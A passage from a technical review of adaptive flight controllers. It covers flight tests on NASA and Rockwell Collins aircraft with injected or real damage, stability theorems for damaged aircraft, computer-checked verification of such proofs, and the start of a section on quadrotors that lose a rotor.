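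Before launch, NASA tested the software on the F/A-18, whose own controller made it imitate the rocket's slow pitching motion. Pilots flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, with and without adaptation. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes a harder test, which used a real vibration in the fuselage at about 9.5 cycles per second.

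The team first shook the aircraft with its stabilators to measure the vibration. They then added a filter and a short delay that amplified the vibration until the control loop was unstable. With adaptation off, the oscillation grew until the stabilators reached their maximum speed, and the pilot could feel the oscillation in the cockpit. With adaptation on, k fell and the oscillation stayed much smaller. The researchers call this the first time an adaptive controller had suppressed such an interaction in flight on a crewed aircraft.

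The adaptive element reduced the vibration but did not eliminate it, and k kept rising and falling as the two terms opposed each other. In a more severe case, which used a different motion sensor, k repeatedly hit its lower limit. When the team repeated the original test with less than half as much fuel aboard, the vibration was weaker and k fell less. The adaptive element therefore adjusted to a difference that its designers had not predicted, although they had sized every instability in these tests to lie within its range.

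The Space Launch System first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the adaptive element worked as intended throughout the launch phase and that its response was within the range they had expected. The launch supports their claim that the element does no harm when a rocket behaves as predicted. Nothing went seriously wrong, so the launch did not test whether the element could save a rocket that departs from its predicted behavior.

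## Subscale aircraft with disabled or missing control surfaces

NASA's fighters carried pilots, so its engineers used only failures that they could switch off in flight. They could fly a small uncrewed aircraft to the point of losing control and beyond, and in 2010 they did so with a scale model of an airliner, again using failures simulated in software. Athena Technologies, a maker of flight controls for uncrewed aircraft, went further by ejecting an aileron from a model fighter in flight in 2007 and a large part of a wing in 2008. That year, two researchers published a stability theorem for aircraft that suddenly suffer damage on one side.

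### A model airliner with failures on demand

NASA's AirSTAR programme flew the Generic Transport Model, a 5.5% scale airliner with two small jet engines, a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. NASA scaled its mass as well as its shape, so it responds as a full-size airliner would, but 4.26 times faster. Its pilot would have less than one second to react to a failure that an airline pilot would have four seconds to handle.

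A safety pilot watched the aircraft from the ground, handled takeoff and landing, and could take control at any time. Between takeoff and landing, a research pilot flew it by radio from a ground station that also housed the computers running the experimental control laws.

The elevator had four segments. To make the aircraft less stable in pitch, software moved the two inner segments in response to the angle of attack, so that when the nose moved up or down, they pushed it further the same way. This left the controller with only the two outer segments, which halved its pitch authority. At the same time, the software reduced roll damping by moving the spoilers (panels on the wings) in response to the roll rate.

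NASA expressed the size of the failure as the percentage of natural stability that it removed. A stable plant with one state shows what the percentages mean:

x' = −(1 − D)x + 2Lu

D is the fraction of stability removed. At D = 0.5, deviations die out half as fast as before. At D = 1, the aircraft is neutrally stable, so deviations neither grow nor shrink, and at D = 1.25 they grow. In pitch, L also fell to 0.5 in all of these tests.

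### What L1 achieved

L1 adaptive control, which estimates disturbances quickly and filters the correction, flew on this aircraft in several test campaigns. A 2011 article by Hovakimyan, the NASA engineer Irene Gregory and colleagues gives the theorem behind the version that flew. The theorem covers disturbances that enter the system at a different point from the control input. These mattered because the pilot commanded the angle of attack, which an elevator changes only indirectly, by pitching the nose up or down.

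The guarantee takes the same form as for the simpler version of L1 but has more detailed conditions. The designer must know a set that contains every possible value of the control effectiveness. Each command must act mainly on its own axis, in a known direction, and the disturbances must have known bounds. The equations omit limits on how far or how fast a control surface can move.

The team designed the controller for a single flight condition, 80 knots at 1,000 feet, and used the same filters and adaptation speed everywhere else. They changed only the reference model, for flight at high speed and beyond the stall. NASA limited research flights to speeds between 40 and 100 knots. At 40 knots, a control surface produces only about a quarter of the force it does at 80, so the same filters and adaptation speed had to work across a large range of control effectiveness even without a failure.

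In June 2010 the pilot flew figure eights while software added test movements to the stick commands on the straight legs. With 50% of the stability removed, the pilot noticed no difference from the undamaged aircraft. At 75%, roll tracking was slightly worse. At 100%, the aircraft kept flying but no longer met its performance targets, and its roll rate oscillated by 20 degrees per second each way. The L1 controller could not handle 125%. The undamaged aircraft tolerated an added delay of 0.125 seconds, which brought the total delay to 0.147 seconds.

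The pilot also flew beyond the stall, where air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. Between 10 and 12 degrees of angle of attack, this aircraft's roll damping changes from stable to slightly unstable, and at about 13 degrees one wing tends to drop. Without feedback, the pilot tried three times to hold an 18-degree angle of attack while keeping the bank angle within 45 degrees, and failed each time. With L1, the bank angle stayed within 15 degrees on both attempts. On one, the aircraft held 18 degrees angle of attack for more than seven seconds, although the elevators were at their limit for about five seconds, a condition the theorem does not cover.

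Before the next flights, in September, the team widened the filter for angle of attack and added a fixed roll-rate feedback that acted only between 11 and 17 degrees (Gregory, Xargay and colleagues, *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*). The wider filter improved tracking near the stall but reduced the total delay the aircraft could tolerate to about 0.117 seconds. The claim that the controller used one set of parameters is therefore correct for the filters and adaptation speed within a test campaign, but the engineers retuned a filter between campaigns, and the gain of the added roll feedback depended on flight condition.

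In September the pilot also flew simulated landings, aiming for a runway drawn on the display above the real ground. Each approach began 90 feet to one side of the runway and 100 feet above it, so the pilot had to make a series of S-turns. The pilot gave L1 a Cooper-Harper rating of 3 on the undamaged aircraft, 5 at 100% and 7 at 125%. Without feedback, the ratings were 4 on the undamaged aircraft and 10 at 100%, where the pilot expected a crash.

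The failures were somewhat more severe than those figures suggest, because the software moved the destabilizing surfaces using sensors that also picked up turbulence. Rough air therefore made the aircraft less stable, and light turbulence probably made the "neutral" aircraft slightly unstable. L1's success at 125% does not contradict the failure in June, because both the task and the controller had changed.

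Gregory, Xargay and colleagues conclude that L1 received some of the best ratings of any controller in the project, without a conventional controller underneath it. This is only partly NASA's judgement, because three of the paper's authors had worked on L1's development. The developers make broader claims on the University of Illinois' *AirSTAR* page. They say L1 maintained the desired performance at 75% and degraded gracefully at 100% and 125%, but they don't mention that it had failed at 125% in June. They also call L1 the only control law to have flown this aircraft beyond the stall, although the pilot had also flown there with no feedback. L1 was the only feedback controller to do so, and nobody compared it with another one.

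The University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment*, a separate log, describes an earlier flight that combined two failures. On 24 March 2010, the pilot flew with L1 for about 14 minutes while the team raised the stability loss to 100%. In the last test, the software also locked both left elevator segments. The developers report that the pilot could still fly the pattern satisfactorily, but they give no rating.

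Before the flights, NASA's pilots had compared L1 with an ordinary feedback controller in a simulator. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues report in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* that the two performed about equally on the undamaged aircraft. When all pitch stability was gone, the pilot rated L1 at 4, while the aircraft under the ordinary controller was prone to pilot-induced oscillation and close to uncontrollable. The researchers call the comparison preliminary because the pilot had not trained for these tasks and did not repeat them.

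### At the edge of control

In two later tests, the control surfaces reached their limits. In September 2010 the team wanted the aircraft to fly slightly sideways with its wings level, to calibrate its sensors. At a sideslip of 8 degrees, the ailerons reached their limit and could not stop the aircraft from rolling. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report in *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work* that the pilot held the stick to one side to oppose the roll. Because the controller used both aileron and rudder for roll, the stick input reduced the rudder deflection, and the aircraft settled at a sideslip of about 7.5 degrees.

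The aircraft stayed under control because it fell half a degree short of its target. The researchers had not planned this, and they note that the aircraft would have rolled out of control if the controller had handled roll and rudder separately. MRAC as derived at the start cannot lower its target like this.

In May 2011 the team deliberately flew the aircraft out of control to collect data. Wind-tunnel models predicted loss of control at an angle of attack of 24 degrees. L1 raised the nose slowly until the elevators reached their limit, at about 25 degrees. Three seconds later the ailerons reached their limit and the nose began to swing sideways, and after another three seconds the aircraft was rolling rapidly. The aircraft then recovered. L1 had kept it near the point of losing control for longer than the pilot could have without feedback, but could not keep it there once the control surfaces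 reached their limits.

### Combined MRAC against a robust baseline

The same aircraft also flew two controllers that Boeing had designed. One was a robust baseline, a conventional controller with fixed gains, and the other added combined MRAC to that baseline. Combined MRAC learns from both the tracking error and the error in its predictions of the aircraft's response.

In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky compare flights from September 2010 that used a baseline controller with and without adaptive augmentation. The difference between the two shows what adaptation added. The landing task was the same as in the L1 flights.

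| Stability removed | No feedback | Robust baseline | Baseline with combined MRAC | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 125% | Not rated | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Adaptation improved the rating by three points at 100% and two at 125%. But each controller was rated only once per case, and the baseline's landing flight encountered significant turbulence. The pilot took the turbulence into account on the undamaged aircraft and considered it irrelevant at 125%, where the baseline rolled at well over 100 degrees per second. The ratings do not establish whether L1 or combined MRAC is better, since each was rated better in one case and they tied in the third.

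The results at altitude were less favourable. At 75%, the pilot reported roll oscillations with both Boeing controllers during pitch manoeuvres, and they were larger with adaptation. At 100%, roll oscillations led the pilot to stop the pitch test with both controllers, and they were again larger with adaptation. This time the adaptive controller flew in rougher air. It also used more rudder, which can overpower the ailerons on this aircraft, and the researchers consider this a likely cause.

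In another test, the software froze both left elevators. Both controllers followed the angle-of-attack command closely, and the adaptive gains hardly changed. The baseline controller was already designed to tolerate a 50% loss of control effectiveness, so this test could not show whether adaptation was useful.

Adaptation slightly reduced the aircraft's tolerance of delay. The baseline controller became unstable with about 0.070 seconds of added delay and the adaptive controller with 0.065. During this test, some roll and yaw gains showed signs of parameter drift, even though the adaptive controller had a dead zone and projection to prevent it.

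One group of gains stayed at its projection limit throughout the landing at 125%, which the pilot called "a wild ride". Projection kept these gains from growing further, but the proof requires the ideal gains to lie within the limits, and the flight did not show that they did. The researchers suspected that the overall gain was too high and that the reference model or learning rates needed adjustment. Like the L1 controller, this one was designed at one flight condition and not specially tuned for landings.

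*Evaluation of an L1 Adaptive Flight Control Law on Calspan's Variable-Stability Learjet* (Ackerman, Xargay and colleagues, 2017) describes a later test of L1 on a crewed jet. The jet's computers can change how it handles, so a test pilot can experience several failure configurations in one flight while the airframe stays intact.

### A missing aileron and a missing wing

Athena's aircraft was a turbojet-powered scale model of the F/A-18. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the flights at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The first was on 18 April 2007, according to Aviation Today's *UAV Adapts to Battle Damage* (2007). AIN (2007) reports that the model took off from a runway and ejected its right aileron after what looked like evasive manoeuvres. The controller detected the change, adapted and landed the aircraft using only satellite and inertial navigation. FlightGlobal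 reports that the first demonstration covered only lateral control.

Rockwell Collins bought Athena in April 2008, and the team flew the model twice more at Aberdeen later that month. The fullest account is *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*, a set of slides by Gavrilets (2008), one of the company's engineers. The right wing lost 41% of its area moment on the first flight and 60% on the second. The model also lost its right aileron on both flights.

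Area moment weights each part of the wing by its distance from the root, so it is a good measure of the effect on roll. Because the missing part is at the tip, the loss is a larger percentage of area moment than of area. A rectangular wing that loses its outer 37% loses 60% of its area moment. Collins Aerospace's *Rockwell Collins successfully controls and lands wing-damaged UAV* (2008) nevertheless describes the second loss as almost 60% of the wing, and DARPA (2008) describes it as the majority of the wing. If the company measured area moment in the usual way, the aircraft probably lost between a third and two fifths of the wing's area.

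Two separate systems controlled the damaged aircraft. The first, which the company called Automatic Supervisory Adaptive Control, was meant to restore control within about a second. It used the whole aircraft as an actuator, changing its angle to the airflow to produce the forces that the missing surfaces no longer could. The second, MRAC, was then meant to restore the original performance within about a minute by raising the gains.

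Gavrilets gives recordings from the flight with the 60% loss. When the wing section came off, the command to the roll surfaces reached its limit, and the supervisory system relieved the saturation. MRAC later raised the inner loop's gain by 40%, and the standard deviation of the roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees. On the final approach, the sideways error soon fell below one metre, and the typical height error was less than a foot.

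The team also briefly switched off the supervisory system after the damage. The aircraft banked to 90 degrees and lost height, and the team concluded that it would have crashed with MRAC alone. This is consistent with a roll command at its limit, since a higher gain cannot move a control surface past its stop.

The slides state that Lyapunov stability theory guarantees MRAC's convergence, but they give no theorem or assumptions. They make no such claim for the supervisory system, which had saved the aircraft. Even a valid convergence proof for MRAC would therefore not have covered the supervisory system's part in the recovery.

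Rockwell Collins flight-tested more severe damage in the summer of 2010. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing* (2010), a company announcement, describes two flights in which parts came off, and also mentions a locked aileron and a landing with the engine off. FlightGlobal reports that the company next planned to put the software on an operational uncrewed aircraft.

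| Flight | Parts ejected | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Right aileron | Landed autonomously |
| April 2008 | 41% of the right wing's area moment, and the right aileron | Landed autonomously |
| April 2008 | 60% of the right wing's area moment, and the right aileron | Landed autonomously; the slides include recordings |
| Summer 2010 | 60% of the right wing, 30% of the right rudder and 30% of the right stabilizer | Landed autonomously |
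| Summer 2010 | 80% of the right wing | Landed autonomously |

The company did not explain in its 2010 announcement how it measured its percentages. If they are also percentages of area moment, a rectangular wing would have lost about 55% of its area in the last flight.

### A theorem for sudden damage on one side

*Multivariable MRAC for Aircraft with Abrupt Damages* (Liu and Tao, 2008) proves a theorem for the kind of damage that these flights imitated. It starts from equations of motion for an aircraft whose mass is no longer symmetrical. In an undamaged aircraft, small pitching motions barely affect roll and yaw, so engineers can treat them separately, but losing part of one wing couples pitch to roll and yaw.

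Liu and Tao simplify these equations by assuming that the aircraft is near straight flight with its wings level and that its centre of gravity has moved only slightly. They cite a study in which the loss of half the left wing moved the centre of gravity sideways by less than 2.5% of the wingspan. The result is a linear plant:

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

The state x has nine entries, which include speeds, angles and rates of rotation. The command u has five, for the elevator, aileron, rudder and two engines. The outputs y are the quantities that should follow the reference model. The matrices A, B and C are unknown and stay constant between failures, but jump to new values when a failure occurs.

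The proof extends the argument for the one-state plant. It uses a function V that measures how far the controller's gains and other estimates are from their ideal values. Between failures, V cannot rise:

V' = −2|ε|²/m²

Here ε is an error that the controller can calculate, and m is a signal that keeps the adaptation from becoming too fast when other signals are large. At each failure the ideal gains jump, so V jumps as well, but only by a finite amount. Adding up the intervals gives

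area under 2|ε|²/m² = V at the start + sum of the jumps − V at the end

With a finite number of failures, the right-hand side is finite. Liu and Tao conclude from this that every signal stays bounded and that the tracking error tends to zero. The controller does not have to detect the damage and needs no information about its timing or size.

The words "finite number" are essential. Suppose a torn surface on the earlier plant, x' = x + 2Lu, keeps catching and coming free, so that L alternates between 1 and 0.25. If the gains have time to reach their ideal values after each change, V jumps to 7.3/g when L falls and to 29.3/g when it returns. Each cycle then adds 36.6/g to the area under 2e². That area grows without limit as the cycles continue, so the tracking error never converges to zero.

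The theorem also does not limit how large the error can become before it settles, because V includes the errors in the gains but not the motion of the aircraft. In effect, the standard MRAC guarantee starts again after the last failure, from whatever state the aircraft has reached.

### Damage outside the theorem

A controller that does not measure every state usually requires a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics and hidden motion that dies out by itself. Both conditions must still hold after every possible failure. The designer must also know how directly each command affects each output, for example whether it changes a rate immediately or only after another motion has built up, and damage must not change this pattern.

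The requirement on signs is harder to satisfy than it was for the one-state plant, where only the sign of L mattered. With several commands, the designer must know the signs of a series of determinants, called leading principal minors, and damage must not change them. Suppose an aircraft originally responds to its elevator only in pitch and to its aileron only in roll, with a strength of 1 in each case. After damage, its immediate responses are

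pitch = 0.25 × elevator + 0.5 × aileron

roll = 0.6 × elevator + 1 × aileron

The first minor, the effect of elevator on pitch, falls from 1 to 0.25 but stays positive. The second falls from 1 to 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or −0.05, and because its sign has changed, the theorem no longer applies. Each surface still pushes in its original direction, but if the aileron cancels the roll caused by one unit of elevator, it also pitches the aircraft by −0.3. This outweighs the elevator's +0.25, so the nose moves the wrong way.

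Liu and Tao describe ways to relax some of these conditions. One redesigned controller needs only an upper limit on how indirect the responses are. Another uses Nussbaum gains, which keep reversing the sign of the control action and increasing its strength until the error settles, so the designer does not have to know the correct sign. While the sign is wrong, the controller pushes a damaged aircraft further from level flight.

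The theorem does not cover other kinds of damage. If all control over one output is lost, the second determinant becomes zero and no gains can restore control. Damage that keeps spreading violates the assumption that values stay constant between jumps. Violent rolling takes the aircraft out of near-level flight, where the linear equations are a good approximation.

Losing part of one wing also makes an aircraft roll steadily towards the damaged side, and the plant in the theorem has no term for a constant push. In the one-state plant, if damage adds a constant v to x' and the pilot holds r = 0, the MRAC command k1 x + k2 r is zero at x = 0, so the controller cannot hold x at zero against the push, whatever its gains are. Designers can add a constant input with its own adaptive gain, as NASA did in the NF-15B's neural network, but then they need a theorem that covers that input.

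The equations also leave out actuator limits. On the flight with the 60% loss, the roll command reached its limit and the aircraft banked to 90 degrees with its supervisory system off. Liu and Tao's theorem would not have covered that flight even if the aircraft had used their controller. They left simulations of damaged aircraft to later work, so they did not test how much damage the approximations can tolerate.

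### How injected failures differ from real damage

NASA's simulated failures fit the assumptions of such a theorem much better than a broken wing does. When software moves an elevator in proportion to the angle of attack, it changes a few entries in the matrices A and B by fixed amounts. The aircraft keeps its mass, shape and balance, and all its sensors still work. A controller that passes this test has handled a failure similar to the one its designers assumed.

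Injecting failures also allows a controlled experiment. NASA could increase a failure in steps of 25%, repeat the test with another controller, and find the point at which each controller failed. A team can test added delay in the same way. In the Boeing tests, however, the software applied the stability failures only on the straight legs, so the pilot did not have to turn the aircraft with a failure active.

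Ejecting part of a wing changes lift, drag, mass and balance together, and has effects that nobody modeled, so the Aberdeen flights are better evidence that an aircraft can survive such damage. But the team chose where the wing would separate, and the break left the remaining structure and actuators usable, which a missile or collision might not.

All five flights with ejected parts ended in a landing, but five flights are too few to rule out a high risk. If the chance of survival were only 55% per flight, all five would still land about once in twenty attempts. Gavrilets' simulations, which varied wind, turbulence and damage, give a survival rate of 100% with 20% damage and 90% with 30%. The slides do not define those damage percentages, so it is unclear how they compare with the damage in the five flights.

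The flights are weaker evidence that MRAC helped than that the aircraft could survive the damage. Roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees between two one-minute periods about three minutes apart, but the wind may have changed in that time. The team could have measured what adaptation contributed by ejecting the same wing section on several flights, keeping the supervisory system on for all of them and turning MRAC off for half.

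## Checking an adaptive flight controller's proof by computer

Five successful landings don't test every way a wing might break. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but a proof on paper may contain a mistake or an unstated assumption. In 2010 Ashish Tiwari, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used a computer to check stability properties of a neural flight controller similar to the one on NASA's F-15. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* mainly covers a direct MRAC design, which adjusts the control signal without first estimating the aircraft's parameters.

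### Four meanings of verification

Jasim and Veres (2017), in *Towards Formal Proofs of Feedback Control Theory*, divide verification into three stages. Engineers write down mathematical assumptions about the machine, prove that the design meets its requirements under those assumptions, and check that the code matches the design. They also run tests in addition to these stages. "Verification" can therefore mean a proof on paper, a proof checked by computer, a check of the code against the design, or testing.

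| Activity | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on paper | The design has a property in every case the model allows | Faulty reasoning, hidden assumptions, a wrong model |
| Proof checked by computer | The same, with the reasoning checked mechanically | A wrong model, or a theorem that differs from what its author meant |
| Check of software against design | The code computes what the design specifies | A bad design |
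| Testing | The machine behaved well in the cases tried | Every other case |

The DO-178B guidelines for airborne software cover checking code against its design. Rushby argues in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that adaptive controllers do not comply because they are not deterministic implementations of a fixed algorithm. That is too strong for a law such as k1' = −g e x, which always gives the same output for the same starting gains and measurements. But its gains depend on the whole flight so far, so testers can sample only a few of the possible histories. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) blamed certification for the fact that commercial aircraft still had no truly adaptive controllers after five decades of research.

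### Tiwari's model

Jacklin supplied the NASA simulation files from which Tiwari worked. The controller combines dynamic inversion with a neural network, as on the F-15. Tiwari analyzed roll, pitch and yaw separately. In each axis, e = xm − x is the tracking error (with the opposite sign from before), I is its integral, f is the unknown acceleration that damage adds, and w is the network's estimate of f:

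e' = −Kp e − Ki I + w − f

I' = e

The estimate w is a weighted sum of signals β1, β2 and so on. Each weight W follows the learning law

W' = −Γβ[I/Ki + (1 + 1/Ki)e/Kp]

where Γ is the speed of adaptation. The feedback gains are Kp = √2 K and Ki = K², with K equal to 3.5 in roll, 2.5 in pitch and 2 in yaw.

NASA's choice of the signals β included the control command, which depends on w, so the command at each instant would have depended on itself. Tiwari left β unspecified, so the results apply to many networks, but Tiwari had to assume something about how well the network's output matches the damage.

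### Searching for a proof with templates

Bounded verification looks for a proof of a fixed form. Tiwari wrote the assumption, the guarantee and a Lyapunov-like function as templates with unknown coefficients:

- Assumption: (w − f)² ≤ a
- Guarantee: e² ≤ c
- Function: V = e² + bI²

The proof works if V falls at a rate of at least ε whenever the assumption holds and the error is above its bound. V is never negative, so it cannot fall at that rate forever, and the error must come back within the bound. The computer must find positive values of a, b, c and ε that guarantee this rate of fall for all values of e, I and w − f. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any such question about polynomials. Tiwari used an algebra program called QEPCAD, which returned a = 1, b = 10, c = 1 and ε = 1. As long as the network stays within 1 of the damage term, the error keeps returning to 1 or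 less, whatever the damage and the initial weights.

Anyone can check the answer by differentiating V:

V' = −2Kp e² + 2(b − Ki)eI + 2e(w − f)

Because I has no limit, the middle term can have either sign and any size, so b must equal Ki. The listed gains make Ki 12.25, 6.25 and 4, but the published coefficients, including those in Tiwari's slides, *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, fit Kp = 5 and Ki = 10. QEPCAD's algebra was sound, but apparently for a controller with slightly different gains. Setting b = Ki repairs the proof for all three axes.

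The proof also does not limit how large the error can grow after it becomes small, because V can rise again while the error is small. Standard linear theory does give a limit. If the network stays within 1 of the damage term, the yaw error eventually stays below about 0.48.

Tiwari then dropped the assumption and tried to prove that e² keeps returning below a fixed multiple of (w − f)². QEPCAD found that no coefficients worked. With a perfect network, this property requires the error to reach exactly zero, but the error only approaches zero. Tiwari weakened the property to allow for this, and QEPCAD then gave a limit on the error of about 22% of the network's mistake. With the listed gains, the same argument gives limits of about 20% in roll, 28% in pitch and 35% in yaw.

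### The assumptions the method exposed

Neither proof uses the learning law, so both would hold for a network that never learned, provided its output is close to f. The hard part is whether the network can get close to f after damage, and the first proof assumes that it can.

Tiwari's third analysis included the learning law but held β and f constant. The equations are then linear, and stability depends on the roots of

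s³ + Kp s² + [Ki + G(1 + 1/Ki)/Kp]s + G/Ki

where G is Γ times the sum of the squared β signals. QEPCAD confirmed that the roots are always on the stable side. By hand, the standard test for a cubic reduces to Kp Ki + G > 0, which holds for any speed of adaptation, although G must not be zero if the network is to learn at all. Tiwari considered constant damage reasonable but constant β a strong assumption. If the signals include the aircraft's rotation rates, they change whenever it manoeuvres.

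In the slides, Tiwari tried to bound the weights when β changes by assuming that some ideal weights W* reproduce the damage exactly, which is the matching condition again. The new function added a multiple of (W − W*)² to V, but the check covered only states where the error exceeded its bound. When the error was below that bound, V could rise and the weights could drift.

A different template removes this gap. Take

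V = pe² + 2qeI + hI² + (1/Γ) × the sum of (W − W*)²

with q = 1/Ki, p = (1 + 1/Ki)/Kp and h = Kp/Ki + (Ki + 1)/Kp. The terms containing the weights cancel, leaving

V' = −2e² − 2I²

for any β, constant or not. The coefficients p and q also appear in the learning law, so its designers probably started from a function like this one. Tiwari's search could not find it because the template had no eI term. When a search like this fails, the controller may still be stable.

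These properties did not cover everything that matters in flight. In simulations with a damaged wing, adaptation greatly improved tracking but caused high-frequency oscillations in yaw. Rushby also doubts that anyone can state useful assumptions about damage, since part of a control surface might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. Flapping would make f change quickly, which would violate an assumption of the third analysis.

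### Indirect and hybrid controllers

An indirect controller estimates the damaged aircraft's parameters and uses the estimates in the dynamic inversion. A hybrid controller combines this with direct adaptation. In NASA's designs, both used recursive least squares, a standard method that updates its estimates with each new measurement. Tiwari did not prove either controller stable, because the estimates converge only with persistent excitation.

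Suppose the true parameters are (1, 1) and every measurement is a multiple of (1, −1). The two terms of the output then cancel, so the output is always zero. An initial estimate of (0, 0) also predicts zero, so the prediction error is zero and the estimate never changes. Tiwari found nearly this situation in NASA's model. With random variation of 0.1% in the data, the estimate improved only slowly, and in one test it was still 10% wrong after 10,000 steps.

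Multiplying all the data by a large constant sped up convergence and improved the simulated flights. This is equivalent to giving the initial guess less weight. It adds no information, and it makes the early estimates more sensitive to noise. The indirect controller did better than the hybrid one, but the simulated damage was linear, which suited the indirect controller.

### Machine-checked control theory in 2026

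Tiwari's results depend on a large algebra program and on rules of inference proved by hand. With a proof assistant, less has to be taken on trust, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. The main proof assistants in control theory are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library of general stability theorems. It includes several versions of Lyapunov's theorem and LaSalle's invariance principle, which can prove convergence even when V' is sometimes zero. It also includes the small-gain theorem, under which two connected systems are stable if the product of their gains is below 1. The filter condition in L1 adaptive control has the same form. But Lean's main mathematical library had no theorem guaranteeing that solutions of differential equations exist for all time, so Doll and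 Shames could not give complete proofs that fixed points of such equations are stable.

In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) proved such a theorem in Rocq for solutions that stay in a bounded region. They applied it to a humanoid robot's estimate of which way is up, and verified that the estimate converges to either the correct direction or its exact opposite. They did not check the stronger claim that almost every starting estimate converges to the correct direction.

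The work closest to adaptive control is *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026), which is about system identification, or estimating a model from data. It proves in Lean that a measurement y = φθ determines the unknown θ if and only if φ is not zero, the simplest case of persistent excitation. It also shows that a textbook lemma about recovering noise from a filtered signal is missing a condition. If the noise at step t is 2⁻ᵗ and the filter subtracts half the previous value, the output is always zero, so nobody can recover the noise from it. For ordinary random noise, the lemma holds with probability one.

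Jasim and Veres proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle in 2017 and later turned to a robust but non-adaptive attitude controller for a quadcopter. The final theorem in their *Verification Framework for Control System Functionality of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2020) assumes that every error vector E is nonzero, which is false because E can be zero. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem as printed proves nothing about the quadcopter. They presumably meant the theorem to apply to each nonzero E. *A Categorical Approach to Four Problems in Control Theory* (2026) warns that a "formal theorem is only as strong as its statement". For two of its problems, only special cases and components have computer-checked proofs.

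Simplifying the model can also change what a proof covers. In *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties*, Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024) checked the stability of a controlled pendulum with KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix software and physics. They replaced the sine of the pendulum's angle with the angle itself because the tool has difficulty with trigonometric functions. The angle, in radians, is 0.5% larger than its sine at 10 degrees and 57% larger at 90 degrees.

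None of these works contains an adaptive-control theorem, although *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) listed adaptive control among the areas to formalize. No machine-checked proof of MRAC's stability, or even of Barbalat's lemma, seems to exist elsewhere. The usual form of LaSalle's principle cannot replace that lemma because the pilot's command makes the equations change with time.

The gap probably reflects a lack of effort. The one-state MRAC proof needs only some algebra, Barbalat's lemma and a guarantee that solutions exist for all time, and the theorem in Rocq is the right kind to provide that guarantee. AI can also do much of the work now. Mejari and colleagues wrote their Lean code with an AI assistant. They cite a far harder AI-generated Lean proof from September 2026, in which OpenAI showed that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break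 down in finite time.

### A rate limit outside the model

Tiwari's equations assume that each control surface reaches its commanded position instantly. The X-15's surfaces were moving at their maximum speed when the aircraft was lost in 1967. To see what this omission can hide, take the healthy example plant and let damage add a constant push f:

x' = x + 2u + f

The plant starts at x = 0 with u = 0, and the pilot wants to keep it there. If the network is perfect, so that w = f from the moment of damage, the error in Tiwari's model stays at zero and every checked property holds.

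Now suppose that u can change by at most 1 per second, with no limit on how far it can go. The fastest possible correction is u = −t, which gives

x = (f − 2)(exp(t) − 1) + 2t

No controller can make x smaller than this bound at any time t. With f = 1.5, x rises to at least 1.3 before it can return. With f = 3, x exceeds 3.7 after one second and 10 after two, and no controller can bring it back.

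Tiwari could reply that f includes every difference between the model and the real aircraft, so it should include the actuator's shortfall too. The theorem then remains true of the rate-limited plant, but no network, however well trained, can satisfy its assumption. If a network could stay within 1 of this larger f, the error would stay bounded, yet x grows without limit. A theorem that holds "whatever the damage" still does not cover this failure, and a computer check of the proof would not reveal that.

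Engineers can monitor a proof's assumptions while the machine runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does this for self-driving software, alongside a KeYmaera X proof about a model of the vehicle. Jasim and Veres proposed checking during flight that V' is still negative, so that the autopilot could warn the pilot or make an emergency landing. In the example with f = 3, the warning would come too late, because the plant is outside its recoverable set as soon as the damage occurs.

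## A quadrotor that loses a rotor: proved, optimised and learned controllers

A quadrotor is a small helicopter that flies on four fixed rotors. If one stops, the aircraft tips over in a fraction of a second unless its controller reacts. Researchers have tackled this failure with control laws proved stable, controllers that repeatedly optimise a prediction of the next second of flight, and neural networks trained in simulation. Because the damage is the same in each case, rotor loss allows a closer comparison between proved and learned controllers than the aircraft described so far.

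### Why the aircraft has to spin

Two opposite rotors turn clockwise and the other two anticlockwise. Each rotor pushes upwards, and the air's resistance to its blades also twists the body the other way. Number the rotors 1 to 4 around the frame, at a distance l from the centre, and write f1 to f4 for their thrusts and c for the twist per unit of thrust. Then

total thrust = f1 + f2 + f3 + f4

roll torque = l(f2 − f4)

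pitch torque = l(f3 − f1)

yaw torque = c(f1 − f2 + f3 − f4)

With four rotors, the controller can set all four quantities independently. If rotor 1 stops, the controller must also switch off rotor 3 to keep the aircraft from pitching, and rotors 2 and 4 must each carry half the weight to keep it hovering level. The yaw torque is then −c times the weight, and neither working rotor can cancel it, so the aircraft spins faster until air resistance balances it.

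A quadrotor that has lost a rotor can still steer by timing its commands to its spin. Rotors 2 and 4 can tilt the body about only one of its own axes, but the spin carries that axis through every compass direction, so the controller can tilt the aircraft any way it needs to. Running rotor 3 gently can help, and also slows the spin. In outdoor flights reported in *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (Ke, Cai and Quan, 2022), a 0.72 kg aircraft spun about 3.7 times a second with one rotor stopped and 6.7 with two opposite rotors stopped.

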